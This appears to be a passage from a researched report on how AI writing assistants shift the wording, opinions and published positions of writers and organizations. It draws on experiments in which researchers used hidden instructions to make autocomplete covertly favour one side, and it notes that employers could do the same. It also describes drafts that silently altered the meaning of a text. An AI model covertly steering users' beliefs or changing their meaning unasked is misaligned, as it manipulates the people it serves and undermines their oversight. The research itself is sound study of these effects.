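All four models missed far more of the changes when the rest of the passage had changed too. Sometimes a model detected a change and approved it anyway, as when DeepSeek described a change from "often" to "always" as a minor shift. With the checklist, which listed specific things to check, such as certainty, frequency and scope, three of the models caught nearly everything. It seems they could detect the changes all along but took "preserves the meaning" to refer to the general message. Many people who approve a polished draft probably read it the same way.

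Because Kaliutau planted the changes himself, these results don't show how often AI editors make such changes. Still, 20 of the 24 AI rewrites he reviewed contained a possible change of meaning beyond the planted one, even though he had instructed the model to keep every fact and qualification. This is a small sample from a single model, and the rate for light editing is probably much lower because the model had to reword every other sentence.

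Studies that measure overall similarity, or that sort texts into for and against, are likely to miss changes of this kind. Suppose the charity's sentence about its beds came back as "We aim to keep around thirty beds open most nights this winter." It has the same subject, number and sympathies as the original, but "aim to", "around" and "most nights" would each give the charity an excuse if it turned someone away.

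## Whether writing with a biased assistant changes what the writer believes

People who write a short text with an assistant that favors one side of an issue tend to end up closer to that side, at least when researchers ask them soon afterwards. Two teams with some members in common have found this with three models and six topics. But all of their participants were giving their own opinions, whereas a press officer writes on behalf of an employer.

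### The first experiment

Jakesch and colleagues showed 1,506 US adults a page that looked like Reddit and asked them to write at least five sentences in reply to a post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3 that argued either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

The assistant's suggestions appeared inline about a second and a half after a writer stopped typing. The writer could accept them word by word with the tab key or ask for new ones.

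To make the assistant one-sided, the researchers put a hidden instruction before the writer's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good, or why it is bad. The model still changed sides when a writer argued firmly against it, so they added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both in place, 86% of the full sentences it suggested took the intended side, as did 62% of its suggestions for finishing a sentence the writer had begun. A software firm or an employer could do the same through standing instructions, without retraining the model.

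The researchers then split the posts into 9,223 sentences and had 500 people label the view expressed in each sentence. When two people labelled the same sentence, they agreed 84% of the time. People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. In a logistic regression, writers with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue the assistant's side. These figures are probably odds ratios, in which case the favourable assistant raised the share of favourable sentences from 28% to about 44%.

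The effect was largest among participants who finished fastest, so some were probably in a hurry. But it was still clear among those who spent four to six minutes on their post (d = 0.34, compared with 0.5 overall). Participants also wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

A survey later in the session asked whether social media is good for society. Among those who had written alone, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved opinion about as far in the other direction (d = 0.19).

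### What that shift means for 100 writers

If 100 people wrote alone and another 100 wrote with the favourable assistant, about 35 of the first group and 45 of the second would say that social media is good for society. The assistant therefore adds about ten favourable answers per hundred writers, but this is a net figure, so more than ten people may have changed their answers, some of them in the opposite direction. The shifts in opinion may also have been small. The survey sorted answers into yes, no and undecided, so many writers could have shifted slightly while only those near a boundary changed category.

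An effect on ten people in every hundred would amount to half a person in a press office of five, and no manager would notice it. Among 1,000 staff who write for a large organization, it would amount to 100 people, which could decide a close staff vote on a policy.

People would be poor judges of whether the assistant had changed their views. Only 30% of participants noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced when it argued against their own view, and 10% noticed when it argued for their view. Most also thought that it hadn't affected their argument. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the task, in case people felt bound by their answers, so they asked at the end what participants had thought beforehand. These recollections also differed between the groups, by 14% of a standard deviation. Chance could explain some of that difference, but people may also have misremembered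 their old opinion as closer to their new one. Staff who misremembered in the same way could wrongly tell their organization that AI hadn't changed their minds.

It seems unlikely that participants were just trying to please the researchers, because only about 14% guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions.

### Testing people before and after

The 2023 experiment covered a single topic and had no reliable record of participants' earlier opinions. It also couldn't separate the effect of writing with the assistant from the effect of reading its arguments. Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, addressed all three problems in two experiments published in *Science Advances* in March 2026.

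*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a first study in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone. Others received suggestions of about 24 words each from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without further help. Everyone then answered a survey that included questions on unrelated topics to disguise the study's purpose.

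On a scale from 1 to 5, the writers with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. An average shift of half a point across 100 writers could mean that 50 of them moved up one step, for example from "not sure" to a mild yes. It could also mean that about 12 went from a firm no to a firm yes, though that seems much less likely. If the standard deviation was around 1.3, the effect size would be about 0.35, somewhat larger than in 2023, possibly because people had weaker opinions about testing than about social media, which they use every day.

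The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole effect. The comparison isn't perfect, though. A list is easy to skim, while suggestions keep appearing at the cursor and fit the sentence in progress, so some of the difference may come from how much attention people paid to the arguments.

About 30% of the writers with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. Because they chose to refuse, they may have differed from the other writers from the start, but that probably makes the result more convincing. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less from it. If the same was true here, the people who refused everything would have been less favourable to testing than average, and without any influence they should have ended up further from the assistant's position than the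 people who wrote alone.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, took a liberal or a conservative side depending on the topic. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who was asked about the death penalty and had typed only "In my view," when the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Compared with their earlier answers, people who used the assistant moved towards its side, while people who wrote alone did not change their opinions. The shift was therefore not due to existing differences between the groups or to the effect of writing an essay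 on such a topic.

Some participants in this experiment learned before writing that the assistant would be biased, and others learned immediately afterwards that it had been. Neither message reduced the shift. "Their attitudes about the issues still shifted," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. But the experiment spread 1,097 people over several conditions and four topics, so it could easily have missed a reduction of, say, a third.

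A writer who knows that the assistant opposes the death penalty can still find its point about the Eighth Amendment reasonable, and will have that point in mind when taking the survey. People warned afterwards can't correct for an influence they don't think they were under. Science News reports that roughly three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

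### How suggestions displace the writer's own ideas

The interviews by Bhat and colleagues help explain how a suggestion can influence a writer who rejects it. Writers normally start by searching their memory for experiences and arguments. They do much of this when they stop typing, which is also when a suggestion appears. One participant said, "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

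Most of the writers interviewed kept any suggestion they broadly agreed with. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Many more suggestions will meet that standard than will match what the writer most wanted to say. Another writer read the first four suggestions in full, came to trust the assistant, and then pressed tab to accept suggestions without reading to the end.

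After accepting a suggestion, writers made it their own by adding examples from their lives or changing the phrasing. One accepted "overall, social media is good for society" and then deleted "overall", unsure whether the benefits outweighed the harms. The writer had thought about the wording, but the sentence still said that social media is good. Writers who disagreed with the assistant sometimes argued against it in their next sentences, and so wrote about a topic it had introduced.

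The 1,291 writing sessions that Bhat and colleagues analysed come from the 2023 experiment, so they add detail to its result but do not independently confirm it. The median writer with an assistant took a quarter of the essay from it (28 of 112 words) but finished only about 10% sooner than the median writer without one. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds per session. The researchers calculated, from how often people writing alone paused, that those people would have had suggestions on screen for only 72 seconds. They attribute the extra 40 seconds or so to reading and judging the suggestions.

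Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it, or 1.65 times the odds when counting only text they had typed themselves. For example, if 20% of people would mention addiction without seeing a suggestion about it, those ratios correspond to about 50% and 29%.

These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever the writer had started. Someone who began a sentence about addiction was likely to get a suggestion about addiction, which would produce a correlation even if suggestions had no effect. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis isn't strictly causal. Comparing the two assistants avoids this problem, because the researchers assigned them at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people with the favourable one wrote more about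 global connections and keeping in touch with friends and family.

### Three explanations for the change in belief

Sterling Williams-Ceci, lead author of the 2026 experiments, told Dolan that they were not designed to show why writing changed people's opinions, but named three possible explanations from psychology.

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of having said or done something that conflicts with one's beliefs. A writer who has argued for standardized testing can't easily take it back, but can ease the discomfort by deciding that testing isn't so bad. In self-perception, people without firm opinions infer them from what they have written, and no discomfort is required. In biased scanning, writing with the assistant brings one side's reasons to mind, and those reasons are still the easiest to recall when the writer gives an opinion in the survey.

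All three predict a shift towards the assistant, but under different conditions:

| Explanation | The shift should be largest when | The shift should shrink when |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | the text contradicts something the writer believes, and the writer felt free to refuse | the writer had a good outside reason to write it, such as an order |
| Self-perception | the writer had no firm opinion beforehand | an outside reason obviously explains the text |
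| Biased scanning | the writer has thought mostly about one side's reasons, whether or not they appear in the text | time passes, or the writer has to list reasons for the other side |

The shift among people who accepted no suggestions fits biased scanning best, since they had thought about the assistant's arguments without putting its words in their essays. The shift doesn't quite rule out the other two explanations, because seeing the suggestions may also have changed what these people wrote themselves. Dissonance looks the weakest of the three. Most participants thought they were expressing their own opinions and that the suggestions were balanced, so they had little reason to feel a conflict.

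An experiment could separate the explanations by asking half the writers to list arguments for the other side just before the survey. If their opinions returned to where they had been, biased scanning would be the likely cause of the shift. Assigning some writers a side and letting others choose would test dissonance and self-perception. The answer matters to employers because those two explanations suggest that people who write on instruction should change their opinions fairly little, while biased scanning suggests that they would change as much as anyone else.

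### From experiments to ordinary office use

Both teams made their assistants much more one-sided than most office software is likely to be. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side, 8% were balanced and about 6% supported the other side, a margin of 80 points. An assistant with a 60% to 40% split would have a margin of 20 points. If the effect on beliefs is proportional to the margin (a guess, since nobody has tested it), d would fall from 0.22 to about 0.055, or two or three writers in every hundred. Researchers would need more than 5,000 people in each group to detect such an effect reliably, far more than either team had.

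An effect of that size could still matter if it built up. Suppose that each session adds a shift s, and that a fraction r of the existing shift survives until the next session. After many sessions, the total approaches

s / (1 − r)

With s at 0.055, the total levels off at 0.11 if half the shift survives each time, and at 0.55 if 90% does. The second figure is larger than the effect in either study. The formula assumes that the tenth session influences people as much as the first, which is doubtful because someone who has already moved has less room to move further. But the total depends most on r, the fraction of the shift that survives, and neither team measured opinions weeks after the writing task.

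*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* provides some evidence that an AI's influence outlasts its use. People sorted images in a simulated medical diagnosis with help from a fictitious AI that made systematic errors, and they kept making the same kind of error when they later worked without it. However, they worked without it only a short time later, and a habit of sorting images isn't much like an opinion on an issue such as the death penalty.

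Participants in online panels also have less at stake than professionals do. In 2023 they received $1.50 for about six minutes' work. But *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) found that even professionals often deferred to AI. In the study, 50 professional analysts used an AI agent to study data and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis there were two defensible options, and the researchers tossed a coin to decide which one the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

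The analysts may simply have gone along with the agent, as Herdagdelen and colleagues acknowledge, and people lose little by deferring when both options are reasonable. But decisions about wording are often like this. "Opposed" and "concerned" are both defensible in a statement about a night shelter, and a busy press officer may see no reason to change the assistant's choice.

Changing what people write about someone can also have an unwelcome effect on what they think of that person. The University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes an experiment on AI-assisted evaluations of job candidates, in which participants became less likely to say they would enjoy working with a female candidate. The paper links this to a known backlash against women who come across as assertive. So if an organization used an assistant to steer its staff's language towards its values, it couldn't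 assume that their attitudes would follow.

### Writing in an employer's voice

Press officers write things they may or may not believe, and psychologists studied a version of this situation long before AI. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, had students spend an hour on dull tasks and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that the tasks were enjoyable. The students paid $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was reason enough to say something untrue, so the better-paid students had no need to change their minds. Self-perception theory predicts the same result, because students paid $20 can see that they said it for the money.

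By this reasoning, staff should shift less than people who write for themselves, because a salary and a manager's request explain the text. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024) casts doubt on this. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues had almost 4,900 people in 39 laboratories write either an essay against their own opinion or a neutral one. Those who argued against their opinion moved towards what they had written. Stressing that participants were free to refuse made no significant difference. Text that employees are required to write may therefore still influence what they think.

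Some features of an employee's job could make the shift larger. An employee writes on the same subject for years, is named on the text as a press contact, and defends its wording to journalists, all of which gives them practice at justifying it. Employees also mostly agree with their employers on the main issues, so a slightly altered version of the official position will rarely seem wrong to them. The Northgate press officer opposes the closure and is certainly concerned about it, so "we are deeply concerned" passes the easy test that Bhat and colleagues' participants applied.

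Staff's beliefs probably shift least on questions where they know the charity's official position well, such as whether it opposes the closure. The assistant is likely to influence them more on questions that nobody at the charity has settled, such as whether to promise a specific number of beds at all, because they have less of an existing opinion and no instruction to check the draft against.

Staff may come to believe official positions by writing them repeatedly, with or without AI. An assistant that keeps to the employer's position adds nothing to this effect. It matters when it pushes the text toward a position the employer didn't choose. A charity's press officer can attribute a blunt statement to the charity's policy. But if the assistant softens the statement when nobody at the charity asked for that, an officer who thinks they chose the words freely has no one else to attribute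 them to.

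## Whether different organizations are pushed toward the same positions

When organizations don't tell an AI assistant what position to take or what reasons to give, it tends to write much the same content for all of them. Language models writing alone produce a far narrower range of arguments than people do, and experiments show that some of this narrowing carries over to texts people write with them. It is much less clear how much this affects organizations' published positions. That depends on how often staff tell the assistant what they want to say and how often they catch drafts that differ from it.

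### How a common view becomes the default

A model's bias towards likely words has a larger effect over a whole text than at any single word. Suppose a statement has three places where 60% of writers would choose conventional wording and 40% something blunter, and each choice is independent of the others. About 6% of writers would be blunt in all three places (0.4³). At a temperature of 0.5, the blunt wording would appear in a model's output only 31% of the time at each place, so about 3% of its statements would be blunt throughout.

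Some of the bias may arise when a model first learns a language. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), researchers fitted thousands of small models to samples from an artificial language and compared the models' variety with the language's own. Most models were less varied than the language, but those fitted to the smallest samples were more varied.

Training on human preferences can narrow a model much further, for reasons that Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, set out mathematically. This training rewards the model for answers that score well with raters, minus a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If a share p of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the best solution to this problem is

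odds of A = original odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. If 60% of raters prefer A, β is 0.1 and the original model had no preference, the odds of A become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The model then writes A about 98% of the time. With no penalty at all, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out, even a 51% majority would lead the model to give only the majority's answer.

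These are theoretical optima, and real training presumably doesn't reach them. Raters also judge which answer is better, not which position their own organization would take.

A model can lose more of its variety when it learns to imitate example answers than in preference training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers release the intermediate versions. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The version trained to reason step by step lost 62% of the original variety when it learned to imitate answers from two other models, and only another 4% in preference training. The general-purpose version lost 38% and 23% at those stages. Both ended up with little more than a third of their original variety.

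### An example with 100 organizations

Suppose 100 organizations each have to publish a statement on the same issue. Without an AI assistant, 60 would state position A and 40 would state position B. Nobody tells the assistant which position an organization holds, and it drafts A nine times in ten. Reviewers catch and correct half of the drafts that contradict their organization's view.

1. The 60 organizations that hold A receive 54 drafts for A and 6 for B. Reviewers correct 3 of the 6, so 57 of these organizations publish A and 3 publish B.
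2. The 40 organizations that hold B receive 36 drafts for A and 4 for B. Reviewers correct 18 of the 36, so 22 of these organizations publish B and 18 publish A.
3. In total, 75 organizations publish A (57 + 18) and 25 publish B (3 + 22).

Almost half of the organizations that hold the less common view (18 of 40) publish a position they don't hold, compared with one in twenty of the others.

If c is the share of contradictory drafts that reviewers catch, the number publishing A is

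60 + (1 − c) × (90 − 60)

so the result always lies between what the organizations think and what the assistant drafts.

| Contradictory drafts caught | Publish A | Publish B | Publish a view they don't hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 42 |
| 50% | 75 | 25 | 21 |
| 80% | 66 | 34 | about 8 |
| 90% | 63 | 37 | about 4 |
| All | 60 | 40 | 0 |

Counting positions across the whole sector can also miss errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. An assistant with no majority bias would draft A 60 times in 100, and the organizations would still publish 60 statements for A and 40 for B, whatever share of contradictory drafts reviewers caught. If they caught only half, 24 organizations would publish the wrong view, 12 in each direction.

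### How much models' arguments overlap

The example assumes that the assistant favours the same position whoever is using it. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found something close to this in whole essays. It compared how invited contributors and models from five companies answered the same questions in 195 New York Times debates. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments when one representative argument was taken from each model. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping up basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human contributors made that argument.

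The gap would probably be smaller for organizations. Editors presumably invite contributors who will disagree, whereas 100 housing charities would agree on many things. Using one representative argument per model also leaves out the model's less typical answers. But the gap was still large in longer essays from Boston Review, where 78.6% of human arguments and 18.4% of the models' were unique. In the newspaper debates that had two clear sides, the models also took a strong stance in fewer essays (63.4%) than people did (76.1%).

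Asking for variety helped only partly. When Kim and colleagues told the models to make their essays as different as possible, a typical model produced about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. Together, the five models produced 98% of the arguments that several people had made, but 68% of those that only one person had made. An organization with an unusual argument is therefore the least likely to find it in a list of AI suggestions.

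Organizations that tell a model which position to argue can still end up with similar supporting reasons. Kim and colleagues gave models a contributor's main argument, background and tone, and asked for an essay from that person's perspective. Among essays that shared a main argument, 18.4% of each model's supporting reasons were unique on average, compared with 41.0% of people's. So two charities that oppose the same closure might end up giving the same reasons for it.

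In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) examined which ideas models gain and lose after their initial training. They asked eight families of open models for the best solution to climate change, using 64 different wordings 50 times each. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times higher in large models that had been through the later stages of training than in the original models. For example, if the original model mentioned renewables in 10% of its answers, the later one would do so in about 83%. Mentions of social and political approaches and of alternative economic systems became less common.

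In a second test, on poverty and homelessness, later training made models more likely to propose universal basic income and job retraining, and cut the odds that they would mention reforming landlordship by a factor of about 22. A housing charity that asked such a model for campaign ideas could easily get a list that leaves out landlords. Universal basic income is not the consensus answer to poverty, so a model's default can differ from what most organizations believe. Organizations could therefore converge on a position that was unusual before they started using AI.

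Part of this narrowing may come from the prompts, which asked for one sentence on the "best" or "most promising" solution. The defaults also vary between models. Nuclear energy became a less common answer in the open models after later training, but Peter and colleagues found it much more often in recent low-cost models from leading developers, such as GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku. An organization that switched suppliers might therefore get different default positions without noticing.

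### Whether people adopt the defaults

A model's defaults affect what organizations say only if people keep them. Bhat and colleagues compare writing assistants to news media, which influence what the public thinks about by choosing which topics to cover. Participants in their study did take up topics from the assistant, but the researchers had instructed the assistant to take one side.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, used an assistant with no such instructions. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the US to write about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to email their boss asking for two weeks' leave. They randomly assigned some to write alone and others to write with inline suggestions from GPT-4o. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without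 AI and 0.54 with it (d = 0.44).

The researchers compared AI-assisted writing from each country with unassisted writing from the other to see which group's writing had changed. Indians who used AI wrote more like unassisted Americans (d = 0.22), while Americans who used AI shifted less towards unassisted Indians (d = 0.12). Software that guessed a writer's country was right for 90.6% of the texts written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. For the leave emails, the closest of the four tasks to office writing, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "India" would have been right for 55% of the assisted emails.

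There is less evidence that people changed what they chose to write about. The assistant's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but the share of Indian participants who wrote about Christmas was almost the same with AI (5 of 36) as without it (3 of 24). Sushi, a frequent first suggestion for food, appeared in three of the Indian participants' essays written with AI and in none written without it. The share of Indian participants who chose an Indian public figure was 44% with AI and 54% without, a difference of only a few people.

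The descriptions changed more clearly. One unassisted writer described Diwali through the worship of the goddess Laxmi, earthen lamps and four days of sweets. An assisted writer mentioned lamps and fireworks, but also "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which could describe a festival almost anywhere. If an Indian charity's appeal changed in this way, it would lose some of what made it recognizable to its supporters, even though its subject stayed the same.

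These results are less certain than they look. Agarwal and colleagues compared every Indian text with every American text on the same topic, with and without AI. This produced almost 7,000 pairs from only 118 people, and their significance test treated the pairs as independent.

Writers also resist some suggestions more than others. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2026) had 414 people write short stories on a phone keyboard. For most of them, the keyboard suggested the next word, and the researchers set these suggestions to make certain characters men or women. The table, calculated from the ratios in the paper, shows how often the character was a woman in stories that specified a gender.

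| Character | No suggestions | Keyboard suggests a man | Keyboard suggests a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 13% | 9% | 42% |
| President | 6% | 3% | 30% |
| Doctor | 14% | 12% | 45% |

Suggesting a man made no significant difference, presumably because most people would have written about a man anyway. Suggesting a woman had a large effect, but men still outnumbered women. Baumler and Daumé estimate that if a keyboard suggested women detectives 26.3% of the time, matching women's share of US detectives, only 17.7% of the detectives in the resulting stories would be women.

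If reviewers behave the same way, the catch rates in the 100-organization example would be unequal. If organizations holding A catch 80% of the drafts for B, because these look odd, and those holding B catch only 30% of the drafts for A, because these look normal, 84 organizations would publish A instead of 75. But an organization with a minority view usually knows it, and may check its drafts more carefully. If organizations holding B caught 80% of the drafts that contradicted their view and the others caught half, 64 would publish A.

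### Whether code is a fair comparison

The best evidence that people can share an assistant and still think differently comes from Burtch. He examined 61,565 entries submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where programmers compete on the same data problem. The entries converged on some choices, such as the seed, an arbitrary number that makes a program's random steps repeatable. Programmers have long favored 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among entries that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 91.9% in May 2026.

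Burtch then measured how similar the entries in each contest were in their literal code and in their approach. The literal code became more similar, mostly in variable names and in routine steps such as loading data and drawing charts, but neither approaches nor the choice of machine-learning algorithms changed significantly. The results were the same for people who had competed since before ChatGPT, so an influx of beginners can't explain them. However, in contests where more of the entries seemed to be AI-written, approaches were also somewhat more alike, although this association was about half as strong as the one for literal code.

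Code is a reasonable comparison when an organization has already decided its position and tells the assistant what it is. If half of the 100 organizations did this and the assistant complied, the number publishing A would fall from 75 to about 67. But code is a poor comparison when the wording is part of the position. A press officer who replaces "oppose" with "are concerned about" changes the organization's stance, unlike a programmer who renames variables and leaves the method the same.

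Programmers also find out sooner when a default is bad. Kaggle scores their entries, so someone who accepts a weak method will see it in the results, while a charity may never discover that a vague statement drove a supporter away. Organizations that share a funder or a regulator may also have good reasons to sound alike. Burtch left out contests that asked mainly for prose, so we can't tell from his data whether the pattern holds for them.

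Karouzos and colleagues found nearly the opposite in models' prose. After training, the models' answers were about as varied in wording as before, or more so, but much closer in meaning. For the step-by-step reasoning model, variety of meaning fell by 78% on a set of questions about contested topics. Some of its answers to those questions still contradicted one another, so a high similarity score doesn't show that the model always took the same side. Both findings could be right, because Karouzos and colleagues tested models alone, while Burtch studied work that people had chosen to submit.

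Stating a position helps only if the model follows it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained three models to favour one side in everyday conflicts of values, such as personal choice against the wishes of a group, and then instructed them to answer from the other side. The models did this easily at first, but as the one-sided training continued, they more often gave the trained answer regardless of the instruction. In most of these failures, the models could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Extra training on that task restored much of the lost ability.

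Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training one-sided, but commercial models learn from a much wider mix of aims. Most of these models will probably write that a charity opposes a closure if the charity tells them to. They may express unusual positions less faithfully, particularly if the prompt describes those positions in general terms and leaves the model to work out the implications.

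### Whether convergence could feed on itself

Organizations publish text they wrote with AI, and developers may later train models on it. If those models favour common positions even more strongly, convergence would reinforce itself. This feedback loop is a hypothesis, and there is evidence for only some of its steps.

In the conceptual paper *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) distinguish model retraining from social reuse, in which people read AI-assisted text and repeat its language. Social reuse can change an institution even if nobody retrains a model.

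Suppose each new assistant in the example learns only from the latest 100 statements and multiplies the odds of A by six, as the first one did when it turned 60 to 40 into 90 to 10. If the organizations keep their own views and still catch half the drafts that contradict them, the number publishing B falls from 25 to 23 and then settles at 22. If each organization instead adopts its last published position as its own view, the number falls from 25 to 15 and then to 9. In this example, retraining reduces the number publishing B only slightly unless staff also take their positions from the published record.

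The evidence on retraining comes from experiments with models. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained indiscriminately on other models' output lose the rarest content, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), who found that developers can avoid this by adding AI text to human text instead of replacing it. Adding AI text seems closer to normal practice, since developers still have the human writing that predates these systems. Co-written text also contains people's words and corrections, so it should do less harm than pure model output.

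The scores that developers use in training could also narrow the range of arguments a model makes, even if its training text contains no AI writing. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic systems for judging essays, including two trained on human preferences. All six favoured essays with common arguments over essays with unique ones in roughly 60% to 75% of debates. Training a model on such scores would reward it for making common arguments.

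A direct test of retraining would compare two models that differ only in whether their training data include organizations' AI-assisted text. Researchers could ask both models to draft statements on questions where organizations disagree, then check whether the model trained on the assisted text produced a narrower range of positions. Social reuse would be harder to test, because organizations also converge for other reasons, such as a new law or a change in what funders want. Researchers would need to follow organizations for several years and compare those that use AI for drafting with similar ones that don't.

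## Whether human review, warnings and better tools undo the shift

Staff who review AI drafts often correct the tone, the facts and anything that doesn't sound like them. But in experiments, ordinary editing and general warnings did little to change the slant of AI-assisted text. Changing the tool worked better, though writers liked the results less. Only indirect evidence supports some of the most promising safeguards, such as checking each draft against a list of the organization's commitments.

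### The Auckland experiment

White, in *Greenwashed AI reports were judged as credible*, describes an experiment that Ruth Dimes and Charl de Villiers ran at the University of Auckland's Business School. They asked postgraduates to use ChatGPT to write a chief executive's statement to shareholders, the kind that accompanies a sustainability report, for a fictional New Zealand forestry company. The students were supposed to keep prompting until the statement improved, and to show what they had done. Most did little more than take the first output. De Villiers suspects they thought it was better than anything they would have written.

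The researchers then ran the statements through software that detects greenwashing, the practice of playing up a company's good environmental record and leaving out the bad. The AI statements scored high for greenwashing. Those that students had edited scored no better than unedited ones from ChatGPT, and further prompts didn't help either.

Other students read the AI statements mixed with three real company reports, without knowing which were which. Although they had studied sustainability reporting and knew what greenwashing was, they rated the AI statements as more credible and were more willing to invest in the companies described. The journal paper on the experiment, *The Impact of Generative AI on the Perpetuation and Detection of Greenwashing*, concludes that generative AI can mimic corporate spin and that participants did little to mitigate it.

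The comparison with real companies is weak because, as de Villiers points out, those companies had problems they had to admit and the fictional one had none. A statement about a company with no accidents or missed targets would probably look rosy whoever wrote it, and readers might well prefer to invest in such a company. A fairer comparison would use students' statements about the same fictional company, written without AI.

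The finding about editing is more solid, because the edited and unedited statements described the same company. But the student editors had no facts to put back, because there were no real events, such as an oil spill, for ChatGPT to leave out. A press officer at the housing charity knows about the thirty beds and could notice that the text no longer mentioned them. The experiment is therefore most relevant to reviewers who don't know the facts behind a text, as is often the case for managers who approve statements from other departments.

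People seem to value human review. *How Stakeholders Perceive Generative AI in Sustainability Reports* (Brune and Hinsberger, 2026) describes an online experiment with 96 people in Germany. Participants found reports co-written with AI as credible as human-written ones, but fully automated reports significantly less credible. This seems to conflict with the Auckland result, but the German readers presumably knew how much AI had contributed to each report, while the Auckland readers did not. If so, a company could gain credibility by saying a person reviewed its report, even if the review changed nothing.

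### What staff say they check

In interviews, people who use AI at work describe editing its text more carefully than the Auckland students did. Staff at mission-driven organizations told Ali and colleagues that AI saved them time on drafting, and that they shifted some of their effort to checking the text and making sure it matched the organization's values.

For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues interviewed 27 people from 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria between July and October 2023. They call making a draft defensible before it goes to a client "release work". A sales lead with dyslexia used ChatGPT for most emails, but corrected them to "sound like me". Others refused to rely on it for statistics, or clicked on its references and found the pages did not exist.

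Much of this work protects the writer's voice and reputation but doesn't necessarily restore a position. For example, one business adviser changed enough of the wording to make the AI's help hard to detect. Someone could reword every sentence of the Northgate statement in the same way and still leave out the promise.

People are more likely to notice a missing point when its absence will soon hurt them. One legal advocate asked for help telling a client, without sounding rude, that his fees were four months late. The advocate would surely have noticed if a polite reply had left out the fees. A charity's press officer has less reason to notice a missing promise about beds, because nobody will ask about them until the winter. Knowledge of the subject also matters. A trainer in the power sector warned that people who use AI outside their own field "cannot review it".

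In *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict*, Ali, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 89 members of Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, a volunteer network that provides food and medical aid during the war, and interviewed 15. Of the 89, 49 used generative AI in this work, and 71% of all respondents agreed that its output usually needed checking. A health coordinator used AI to organize material but took the core idea of each project from volunteers and the communities they served. A project manager had AI write only the overview and objectives of a project, then added names and budgets by hand.

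The project manager did this to protect people's safety, but it also kept the AI from changing those details. The Northgate officer could do the same by asking the assistant for two sentences of background and then typing in the promise about the beds. This protects the promise only if nobody later asks the assistant to polish the whole statement.

Donors' suspicions about AI use can also affect what reviewers look for. One team in Sudan wrote a funding proposal themselves and used AI only to organize it and make tables. The donors told the team they thought AI had written the whole project. A team with that experience might reasonably use its next review to remove signs of AI, which would leave less time for checking whether the promises in the proposal were still the right ones.

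Many of the people interviewed take review seriously, but they can only describe the mistakes they noticed. Röttger and colleagues found that participants left most AI paragraphs unedited, but accept that writers may edit more when their jobs or reputations are at stake. Still, these participants were well placed to spot changes because each had just written their own paragraph on the same subject.

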